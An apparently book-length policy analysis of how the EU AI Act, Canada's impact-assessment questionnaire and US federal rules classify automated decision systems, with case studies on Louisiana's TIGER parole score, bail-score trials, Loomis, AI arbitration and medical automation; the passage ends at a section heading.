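The Home Office defended its old visa streaming tool by saying that it allocated applications and did not decide them. The draft guidelines are strict enough to rule out that defence for a machine-learning system that labelled EU visa applications green, amber or red. Giving an application a score or rank goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and the colour would shape how closely an officer examined the case.

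Such a system would also fail because no system that profiles people can use any of the four exemptions. The Act uses data protection law's definition of profiling, which covers evaluations of a person's health, reliability, economic situation or likely behaviour. Predicting which visa applicants will overstay is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be. A customs system that rates a shipment's risk from its route and container number does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

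The people profiled need not be the ones the decision concerns. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Because the software profiles the recruiters, the exemption for detecting patterns does not apply.

Most of the scores discussed so far estimate something about an individual, such as a patient's urgency or a defendant's likelihood of reoffending. The exemptions are largely irrelevant to systems that produce such scores, and matter more for software that does the filing, searching and checking around a decision.

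### Oversight as a duty under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer summarises it, an overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, read the output correctly, and be able to reject it or shut the system down. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

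These articles require oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but they contain no general requirement for a person to review every case. For remote biometric identification, the Act usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For the triage kiosk, it might be enough to have a supervisor who watches the queue on a screen and can move patients or shut the kiosk down. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a system needs, but not its class. The GDPR's separate restrictions on fully automated decisions would still apply to the kiosk.

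Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that regulators cannot easily verify the ability that Article 14 requires. They can see that a hospital appointed an overseer and paid for training, but neither fact shows that the overseer would notice a wrong output. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is good evidence that professional training does not eliminate automation bias, but the figure is a share of the clinicians' errors, so it does not measure what proportion of the AI's mistakes they caught.

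Bauer also reads the draft guidelines as keeping a system high-risk if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn the output. Under the Commission's stricter position, a listed use stays high-risk even if the reviewer can overturn every output, unless an exemption applies.

### Article 7 and changes to the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they fall within the annex's eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. Article 7 sets out the criteria it must consider, which are much closer to a risk assessment than the classification test is. They include how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that could cause harm. The Commission must also consider how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out of it, how easily anyone can correct or reverse it, and whether the people affected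 are in a weak position relative to the deployer.

Together, these criteria cover both full automation and mandatory use. But they apply to whole categories of use, and only when the Commission considers changing the list, which it must review every year. A hospital that replaces its nurses with kiosks does not have to apply them. If employers across Europe began letting the outputs of some unlisted kind of software take effect without human review, the Commission could use the criteria to add it to the list, but only after the software had begun affecting people.

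### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has required departments to score their automated systems since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker. This includes systems with fixed rules, so a system like Robodebt would need an assessment in Canada.

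The current questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of those points and questions about impact for up to 52. The department divides its total by the maximum. A result of up to 25% places the system at Level I, 26% to 50% at Level II, 51% to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

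The level then determines the role of the human decision-maker. Before its 2025 revision, the directive allowed Level I and II decisions to take effect without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process had to include specific points for human intervention, and a person had to make the final decision. The Secretariat's 2026 guidance still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

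This reverses the order of the American medical device exemption, where the clinician's role helps determine how the law treats the software. It sensibly reserves staff time for the decisions that matter most. But it assumes that a human decision is safer whenever the stakes are high, and the benefits office's figures showed that this is not always true. Reviewers' performance therefore still has to be measured, and the level is a reason to measure it.

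A second set of 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, covers mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level III and a person must make the final decision. With 62, its risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it drops to Level II. The deduction moves any system with a risk score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

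The deduction makes sense to the extent that the measures reduce harm, but many of the points are for documentation, which may do little for a person who receives a wrong decision. In an earlier version, a department earned 2 mitigation points for answering that its staff could override the system, the same as for keeping an audit trail of the system's recommendations. The staff's power to override could therefore help the department qualify for a lower level, where it would no longer need a person to decide.

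The scores are also less exact than they look. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports, from interviews with the team responsible, that officials set the points by judging how significant each question is relative to the others. One of those officials acknowledged that the quality of assessments varied. Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, and the Secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has not investigated a risk can therefore score lower than one that investigated it and found a problem.

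### Thirty points for employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada used the questionnaire for a machine learning model that sorts requests to recalculate employment insurance benefits. New information from employers generates about 300,000 such requests a year, the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic, and officers could not keep up. The department uses the model on old claims that have ended or gone dormant. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes how the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the requests where the model predicts no change and send officers the ones more likely to change the rate.

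The department scored the system at 30 points, which made it Level I. Two of those points came from describing it as partial automation, meaning that it supports an officer with assessments, recommendations, "intermediate decisions" or other outputs. That description fits the requests that go to an officer better than it fits the closed ones, which officers recalculate only if the claimant asks or a random spot check selects them. The department may have regarded closing a request as an intermediate decision, but it is the final decision for a claimant who was owed more money and never asks for a recalculation, unless a spot check selects the request.

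The answer "full automation" appears to have been worth 4 points. The questionnaire had a maximum of 126 points at the time, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance, so 30 points was 23.8%. The impact section, which contained the question about automation, was worth up to 42 points. Its other questions seem to have accounted for 38 of those, assuming that its four-step questions ran from 1 to 4. This estimate is based on the points recorded in this assessment and in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the immigration department's assessment of a work permit tool.

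Changing the answer would therefore have added 2 points, for a total of 32, or 25.4%. That score falls between the published ranges for Level I, which ends at 25%, and Level II, which starts at 26%. If the tool rounded the figure down, the system would have stayed at Level I. If it treated anything above 25% as Level II, the department would have needed an outside expert's review, a plain-language notice to claimants and an individual explanation whenever it denied a benefit. Neither level would have required a person to make the decision.

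The notice could have mattered more than the other requirements. As one safeguard, an officer will recalculate a claim if the claimant enquires, but Level I does not require the department to tell claimants that a model is involved. People are unlikely to enquire about a recalculation if they do not know it has been closed.

Other answers affected the score at least as much as the officer's role did. The system gained 4 points for using data from several sources and another 4 for connecting to other IT systems. The employment department also answered that the stakes were not very high, which added no points. The immigration department gave the opposite answer for work permits and gained 4 points. If the employment department had done the same, its total would have been 34, or 27%, which is clearly Level II.

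None of the risk questions in that version covered how often the system was wrong. In a comment, the department wrote that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. This could mean that the model recognises 90% of the claims that need no change. If there were 60,000 such claims, officers would needlessly receive 6,000 of them, and the figure wouldn't show how many underpaid claimants had their requests closed. It could also mean that 90% of the requests the model marks as "no change" are marked correctly. In that case, closing 60,000 of them would close 6,000 that should have led to a different benefit rate. Some of those claimants would have been owed money, and others would have been overpaid.

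The random spot checks are a good safeguard because they can reveal errors that claimants never notice. Their value depends on how many closed requests officers check and on what the department does when it finds errors.

The questionnaire has since improved on this point. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about how badly people could be affected if the system wrongly overlooked them, and another about what proportion of clients the system covers. Both would apply to the closed requests. The question about automation still offers only two answers, full or partial, so a department whose system decides some cases and advises on others has to choose one.

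### The American "principal basis" test

The US government uses a third approach for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they document why a particular system is not.

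A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the requirements just by adding a reviewer. But the test depends on how much weight the output carries. The triage score would clearly be a principal basis for the kiosk's decisions, but probably not for those of a nurse who examined every patient and occasionally glanced at the score.

"A principal basis" is a higher threshold than the EU's material influence, and the visa streaming tool falls between them. Its colours influenced how closely officers examined a case. Yet officers at Croydon granted nearly half of the red applications, so an agency could argue that the colour was not a principal basis for the outcome. That argument would be weaker for green applications, almost all of which were granted. The tool could therefore meet the threshold for green applications but not for red ones.

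The American test comes closest to classifying systems by how decisions are made in practice, which also makes it hard to apply. The memorandum sets no percentage of agreement between decisions and outputs above which an output becomes a principal basis, and the agency that wants to use the system is the first to judge how much weight the output carries.

### When the reviewer leaves after classification

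Suppose an organisation classifies a system while staff review every output, then removes the reviewers a year later. The software and its purpose stay the same.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk when the nurse is removed, and this change alone does not prompt a new classification. Other duties may still cover the change. If the provider's instructions call for a trained nurse, a hospital that installs the kiosk without one breaches its duty to follow them. Public bodies and some companies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before they first use it. They must update the assessment when those measures change. However, if the instructions already allow use without a nurse, a private hospital might have little to do beyond showing that somebody can still oversee the kiosk.

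The consequences are greater for a system that was exempt. If an office buys software that gathers legal provisions for its benefits officers, then configures it to recommend refusals, the change in intended purpose makes the system high-risk, and the office takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25. An organisation can also take on these duties by substantially modifying a system that was already high-risk. It is less clear whether removing a reviewer counts as a substantial modification. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

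The Act may not cover older systems. It applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, given in the draft as 2 August 2026, only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private company could argue that dismissing its reviewers does not change the system's design.

Canadian departments have a more direct duty to review and update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope of use changes. At Level III or IV, removing the person who makes the final decision would breach the directive as it stood before 2025. At Level I or II, a department could remove its reviewers and still comply. If full automation still adds only 2 points more than partial automation, the new score will rarely move the system to another level.

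Under M-25-21, removing human review can change a system's classification. A score that was one consideration among many becomes a principal basis for the decision once nobody looks at anything else, and the agency must then test the system and offer appeals. This is the right response to the added risk, provided the agency notices the change and classifies the system again.

All three depend on somebody noticing a change. This is easy when a hospital installs a kiosk, but much harder when managers raise daily targets, leave posts vacant or start to question staff who disagree with the software. In those cases, the instructions still name a reviewer and the questionnaire still records partial automation. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever the number of managers fell below the agreed eight would have caught a change at Croydon that none of these classifications would register.

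## Courts, prisons and parole

Until August 2024, Louisiana's parole board could free a prisoner whom a risk score rated as a moderate risk. A state law then removed that power, changing the role of the score without changing how officials calculate it.

### Louisiana's TIGER score

TIGER estimates how likely a prisoner is to return to prison after release. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University, and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who teaches there, developed it with the state's corrections department. Nordyke told Verite News and ProPublica that the aim was to direct addiction counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend. A 2017 federal grant record supports this account. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, funded a project that would use TIGER to plan services for 1,000 people at moderate to high risk, so a moderate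 rating was supposed to bring a prisoner more help.

TIGER was also used for parole early on, and LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) credits the score with guiding release decisions since 2018. Shihadeh blamed the state's previous tool, which rated most prisoners as medium risk, for keeping people in prison who posed little danger. Law students at the university cited low TIGER scores when they argued for their clients' release. The developers therefore welcomed the score as evidence for the parole board, which is very different from making it a condition that the board cannot waive.

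According to the amending law, Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), a low-risk rating used to be one of the conditions for parole by majority vote, and a prisoner without one could still win parole if every member of the panel agreed. Now every grant of parole requires both a unanimous vote and a low-risk rating. The official summary, Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), lists the other conditions, including three years without a major disciplinary offence and 100 hours of pre-release programmes where the prison offers them.

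Parole refusal is now fully automated for prisoners rated moderate or high risk, while those rated low risk must still persuade a panel of people. In contrast, the Home Office's rule for simple visa applications requires a second person only before a refusal.

ProPublica's reporters compared two men with the same rating and similar criminal records. The parole board heard Alonzo Allen's case in 2021, when he was serving 40 years for carrying a gun and for drug offences. A warden praised his work on overcoming addiction, and one board member asked whether his rating might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to free him. Nearly four years later he was driving trucks full time and had not violated his parole. Calvin Alexander, who was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes and learned a trade, and had a hearing date in September 2024. Two months before the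 hearing, officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible.

One success doesn't show that the board was usually right when it disagreed with TIGER. Some members had refused to parole anyone rated moderate or high, so the score already decided some votes in practice. But Allen had a hearing where people could examine the rating, while Alexander never had a hearing.

### A cut-off for services and a cut-off for parole

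A 40% chance of reoffending can justify offering someone a course without justifying a bar on parole. Suppose that acting on a person who would reoffend brings a benefit B, while acting on a person who would not reoffend does harm H. If the chance of reoffending is p, acting does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when

p > H/(B + H).

For a place on a counselling course, H is some wasted time and money. If H is one-ninth of the benefit, the threshold is 10%, so a prison should offer the course to a whole group in which 40 of every 100 people would reoffend, even though the other 60 do not need it. With parole, acting means keeping the person in prison, so H is months or years of confinement for somebody who would not have reoffended. If H is as large as the benefit, the threshold is 50%, and the state should not deny parole to the same group.

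Supporters of the law could reply that preventing a crime matters more than an early release. If B is three times H, the threshold falls to 25%, and excluding everyone in the group does more good than harm on average. That weighting cannot be derived from statistics, so somebody has to choose it for parole specifically. The law requires only a "low-risk level designation" from a validated instrument that the corrections secretary has approved, and it does not state what probability counts as low.

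A hearing could also help separate the 60 people from the 40. Cancelling it saves the board's time but loses information that a warden, a victim or the prisoner might have supplied.

The original use could also cause harm. A corrections official told LSU that too much supervision can raise the risk posed by low-risk people, because it takes them away from their jobs. But staff can take someone off an unsuitable programme within weeks, while a year spent in prison is irreversible.

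LSU reports that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, based on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. Between 42% and 47% of people leaving prison there had returned within five years. A tool that predicted nobody would return would have been right 53% to 58% of the time, so 80% is a substantial improvement, but it still means that up to one prediction in five is wrong. The figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are people wrongly rated above low risk, whom the law bars from parole.

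### Inputs that a prisoner cannot change

TIGER relies mostly on a prisoner's past, including their crimes, age at first arrest, work history and any earlier parole revocations. According to ProPublica, it does not account for what prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves.

Fixed inputs have some advantages. Past conduct can predict future conduct reasonably well, and a prisoner cannot lower the score by sitting through classes without learning anything. The score's omissions mattered less while it was advisory, because board members could consider recent conduct themselves. Tony Marabella, a former board member, told reporters he had cared more about what moderate-risk prisoners had accomplished than about the rating.

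When a parole board must follow a risk score, its members' irrelevant impressions cannot affect the decision, but neither can relevant facts that are missing from the data, such as remorse. If the score's inputs are also fixed, a prisoner's conduct cannot correct a wrong rating, which will usually still be wrong five years later. The only remaining remedy is to find a mistake in the records.

Under Louisiana's current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, prisoners must complete programmes to qualify for parole, but a score that ignores those programmes can still disqualify them. The board must still consider a prisoner's conduct and attitude in prison, although this can no longer help anyone whose rating is too high. The secretary could ease the problem without new legislation by approving a validated instrument that counts recent behaviour.

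Fixed inputs can also carry past disadvantage into the decision. Megan Stevenson, the economist who studied Kentucky's law on consulting risk scores, told ProPublica that employment history counts against people from poor areas and that drug convictions reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black. These are good reasons to test the score's errors by race, but they don't show how large any difference is.

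### Effects and current status of the Louisiana law

In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, Louisiana's parole board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people. ProPublica reports that it held 714 hearings and paroled 185 people in the next two years. At the earlier grant rate of about 48%, 714 hearings would have produced roughly 343 paroles. On that calculation, holding fewer hearings accounts for about 515 of the 673 fewer paroles, and a lower grant rate accounts for the rest.

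TIGER caused only part of this. The state also lengthened the required period of good conduct, and the board's executive director pointed out that an earlier reform had already released many of the people who were easiest to parole. New board members and the unanimity rule probably lowered the grant rate. Officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between 1 August and 13 December 2024, which is the clearest count of its own effect. About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the total, had moderate or high ratings, but many were ineligible for other reasons.

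The law's sponsor, State Senator Patrick McMath, argued that unrealistic applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. Such delays would be a fair reason to sort applications, but the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which weakens the claim that the board needed a lighter caseload.

The low-risk condition was still in the statute in July 2026. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) also lists a low-risk determination among the existing requirements for people who committed their offences as juveniles. In *Advancing Reentry* (2026), the advocacy group Parole Project welcomed several smaller changes, including more time to finish required programmes after a conditional grant, but described no change to the rating rule. The number of people affected should shrink over time, because another law abolished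 parole for most offences committed on or after 1 August 2024, according to Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024).

The US Constitution forbids states from increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the rating rule appears to do this to people sentenced when parole was still available to them. The state could answer that it changed only the parole procedure, not the sentence. No court appears to have decided the question.

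### The Dane County trial

Louisiana made its score binding without testing whether it did better than the board. The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment mentioned earlier took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. For two and a half years, court commissioners, who act as judges at a defendant's first appearance, received the score in half of eligible cases and were free to disagree with it. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* explains that the tool uses nine factors to estimate the chances of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent crime. The factors include age and criminal history but not race or gender, according to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which ran the trial.

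In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases that could end in cash bail or in release on a signed promise to return. They counted two kinds of error: imposing cash bail on someone who would have attended court and committed no offence without it, and releasing someone without cash bail who then missed court or committed an offence.

Only the second kind is directly visible, because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done without it (the selective label problem). Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that judges who don't see the score release 750 of 1,000 people without cash bail, and 525 of these stay out of trouble. Judges who see the score release 760 of another 1,000 without cash bail, and 534 of these stay out of trouble.

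Let K be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if everyone were released. K is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Judges without the score imposed unnecessary bail on K − 525 people, and judges with it did so on K − 534. The score therefore spared nine people unnecessary bail, whatever K is. We can count the mistaken releases directly, and there were 225 without the score and 226 with it.

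In the real trial, the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of judges' bail decisions.

Evaluating the score on its own is harder, because no defendant had a case decided that way. Where judge and score agree, they make the same errors, so only disagreements affect the comparison. Suppose judges released 200 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and 50 of them got into trouble. The judges made 50 errors in these cases, and the score would have made 150. Suppose judges also set cash bail for 60 people whom the score would have released. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved if released, but even if the score was right about all 60, it would still have made 40 more errors than the judges. If there were 150 such people instead, the score could have made anywhere from 50 fewer errors than the judges to 250 more, and nobody could tell which did better.

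The researchers used limits of this kind and found that the score alone generally did worse than judges, whether or not the judges were given the score. It also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. A later version of the paper tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it also did worse, although that model was much weaker than those available in late 2026.

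The comparison depends on how seriously a county takes each kind of error. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that the score's recommendations were too severe unless a county considered missed court dates and new crimes very serious, in which case it might prefer the stricter score. The preliminary data also suggested that the score widened an existing difference in how judges treated men and women but left racial differences largely unchanged.

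This is good evidence against replacing Dane County's commissioners with that score. It is weaker evidence about other tools, because a better predictor might beat the same people. In one systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the accuracy of six pretrial tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tool with an accuracy of 0.7 rates a person who will reoffend as riskier than one who won't about seven times in ten.

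Before it had the trial's results, the county decided to print the score for eligible defendants in custody. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would begin doing so on 3 January 2020, four years before the researchers summarised their final report for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

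Missing outcomes are a somewhat different problem in prisons, because Louisiana can eventually observe what people rated moderate do after serving their full sentences, but not what they would have done on parole. ProPublica reports that 22.2% of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. Parole supervision may have lowered the rate, but the board had also chosen the people it thought least likely to reoffend, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

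### Young defendants in Virginia

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, found that judges and the state's risk score were not predicting the same thing, contrary to what all these comparisons assume. Virginia had introduced the advisory score to help judges identify people convicted of non-violent offences whom they could safely keep out of prison.

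Judges responded to the risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges often showed leniency to young people, whom they considered less blameworthy, although the score rated them as riskier because young people are more likely to reoffend.

A judge who is lenient with a high-risk 19-year-old has wrongly overridden the risk score if the only goal is to predict crime, but may have decided correctly if a sentence should also reflect blame. A study that counts every such decision as a mistake will overstate how badly judges predict. Making the score binding would also change sentencing policy by removing a form of leniency that no legislature had voted to abolish. A state could write leniency for young offenders into the rule, but it would have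 to decide openly how much to allow.

### The conditions in *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on such a score. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison had mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, at the hearing. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because its formula was secret, and that it described groups of people although he was entitled to an individual sentence.

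The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores in future. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may use a score to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and on what conditions.

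Pre-sentence reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge in writing that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. Another required warning is that users must keep monitoring the tool and adjusting it as populations change. The report must also explain that the score identifies high-risk groups and that the corrections department originally used COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

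The court reasoned that judges could use their discretion and other information to disagree with a score. It recognised that letting a score determine the sentence would raise a constitutional problem. The ruling therefore depends on human review, but it requires no evidence that judges catch errors. A judge who gives the score great weight can usually cite other reasons for the sentence. The warnings may not help much either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and bankers who had been warned followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one.

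Louisiana's law makes an unfavourable rating decisive, which the Wisconsin court avoided doing in *Loomis*. But *Loomis* concerns sentencing and does not bind Louisiana. American prisoners have no general constitutional right to parole, so a state has more freedom to restrict it than to automate a sentence.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act include helping a judicial authority to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Tools that predict reoffending for law enforcement authorities are listed separately. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of which court uses count as high-risk.

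| Probably high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Drafting a small-claims judgment or an order to pay an undisputed debt | Transcribing a hearing |
| Suggesting which precedents apply to the facts and how | Searching a database by keyword or area of law |
| Grouping similar claims and proposing text for the decision | Only extracting and grouping the facts of similar claims |
| Summarising the key arguments in a transcript for the judge | Finding where a topic came up in a recording |
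| Assessing whether a court has jurisdiction | Assigning cases by judges' workload and specialisation |

A court-appointed expert may count as acting on the court's behalf, so software the expert uses to prepare a report can be high-risk. The same kind of software falls outside this entry when one side's lawyers use it, even though a judge may rely on what they submit.

The Commission accepts that errors in a transcript can affect people's rights, but it does not treat transcription as judicial assistance. That makes sense for classification, because otherwise almost all court software would be high-risk. A court should still assess the hazard, because even a careful judge can reach the wrong result if a transcript omits the word "not" from a witness's evidence and nobody checks the recording.

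Recital 61 of the Act states that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation but creates no separate prohibition, and the Act's list of banned practices does not mention automated judgments. Protection against them therefore comes mainly from other law, including the right to a hearing before an independent tribunal. The term "human-driven" also does not specify how carefully a judge must examine a draft, so a judge who signed 200 software-written payment orders an hour might meet the recital's wording but not its purpose.

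### Automated payment orders and arbitration

Some legal decisions already take effect with very little human examination. German courts have processed payment orders by computer for decades. A creditor files a claim, and the court issues an order without examining whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object and does not have to give reasons. If the debtor objects, the dispute can go before a judge. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which the debtor has another two weeks to contest.

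This arrangement handles undisputed debts at low cost, and if a debtor objects, a person becomes involved before the creditor can win. Its weakness is that failing to respond counts against the debtor, as it did under Robodebt, so a court that relies on objections needs to know whether people receive and understand its orders.

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone. The software summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the final award, so the software is a decision-support system even though it is called an arbitrator.

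A provider that dropped the human arbitrator would face different rules in different countries. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person. The US Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require a human arbitrator, and scholars disagree about whether its wording assumes one.

Consent justifies more automation in arbitration than in a criminal court. Two construction companies can compare the price and speed of an AI arbitrator with those of a human one, and either can refuse the AI. Consent means much less if a company puts an AI arbitration clause in the standard terms that a customer must accept to open an account, because anyone who needs the service must then, in practice, accept the AI arbitrator.

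Reviewing an automated decision before it is issued matters more in arbitration than in a court whose judgments are open to a full appeal. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is usually not enough, and the US Supreme Court has held that parties cannot add grounds for review under the Act by contract. A wrong automated award would therefore probably stand unless the parties had agreed in advance to an appeal before other arbitrators.

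### The case for a human judgment

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that people are owed a human judge even if a machine would make fewer errors. In a democracy, they say, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A human judge lives under the same criminal law as the defendant and could in principle stand in the defendant's place. In their view, a machine can't judge the defendant as an equal because it could never be in that position.

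This argument is strongest where a decision condemns somebody or assesses whether a person has changed, and much weaker where it concerns an undisputed invoice. Allen's hearing was partly about prediction, but it also let him answer the rating and required people to respond to him. Better statistics would not replace either of these functions.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq finds the usual grounds for such a right weak, partly because human decisions can be as opaque and biased as automated ones. Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh proposes evaluating an AI judge by its output. If its written opinions persuade expert readers as well as human judges' opinions do, Volokh sees no reason to reject them because of how they were produced.

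Public opinion gives each side some support. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in experiments that people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave clearer decisions. The gap also seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the judge understood the person. Some of the preference for human judges might therefore fade if people came to trust the machine's results. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a right does not depend on how many people feel its loss.

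Consistency is a serious argument for automated decisions, since a right to human judgment does little for a defendant who draws an unusually harsh judge. But consistent treatment is only as good as the rule being applied. Under Louisiana's present law, Allen and Alexander would both have stayed in prison.

Delay can also be unjust. A defendant who waits a month in jail for a careful hearing may lose a job and a home, so a quick automatic release could do more good than a better decision made later. This supports automation only where a shortage of people causes the wait, and the falling number of parole hearings in Louisiana is not evidence of such a shortage.

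In many civil disputes, the realistic alternative to an automated decision is no decision. A tenant owed a £300 deposit may never sue if a lawyer costs more than the claim, and a cheap automated ruling with a right to go before a judge would leave that tenant better off. This argument is much weaker where the state uses the system against someone who did not choose to bring a case.

The replies about delay and access mostly support automating decisions that help the person concerned or that the person can easily reopen. Louisiana had something close to this in "administrative parole", which legislators repealed in 2019. Eligible prisoners could leave without a hearing, though for some offences the prosecutor could object and ask for one. A low TIGER score could allow release without a hearing today, leaving the board more time for prisoners rated moderate or high. The state would have to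 check how many people rated low went on to commit serious crimes, because nobody would have examined their cases before release.

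## Diagnosis, treatment and health insurance

Like automatic release for low-risk prisoners, several medical systems already decide the cases that look simplest without a clinician, such as a normal chest X-ray, a healthy retina or a repeat prescription, and refer the rest. Mistakes in these cases are hard to notice because patients who are told that nothing is wrong usually stop seeking help.

### What a clinician's reading adds

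A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia may also see a broken rib or a small tumour, which doctors call incidental findings. Software built to detect pneumonia reports only pneumonia. This does little harm while a radiologist reads every image, but if the hospital removes the radiologist, nobody looks for other conditions. An assessor therefore has to consider what clinicians used to notice, as well as how accurately the software detects pneumonia.

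Clinicians also deal with bad inputs, for example by retaking a blurred image or asking a confused patient the question again. *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. In the experiment, 1,298 people in the UK worked through written medical scenarios. When large language models were given the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group, partly because they left out important details. Newer models may ask better questions, but accuracy on complete written cases is still a poor guide to accuracy when patients describe their own symptoms.

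Someone also has to recognise patients who differ from those the system was tested on. A doctor can see that a patient is pregnant or has had eye surgery and disregard a score that wasn't meant for such patients. Without the doctor, the clinic needs explicit rules about which patients the system may assess, and staff to apply them.

As at the triage kiosk, an error lasts longer when no clinician reads the output. A wrong test result may go uncorrected until the next scheduled test, or until the patient gets worse.

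### Diabetic eye screening

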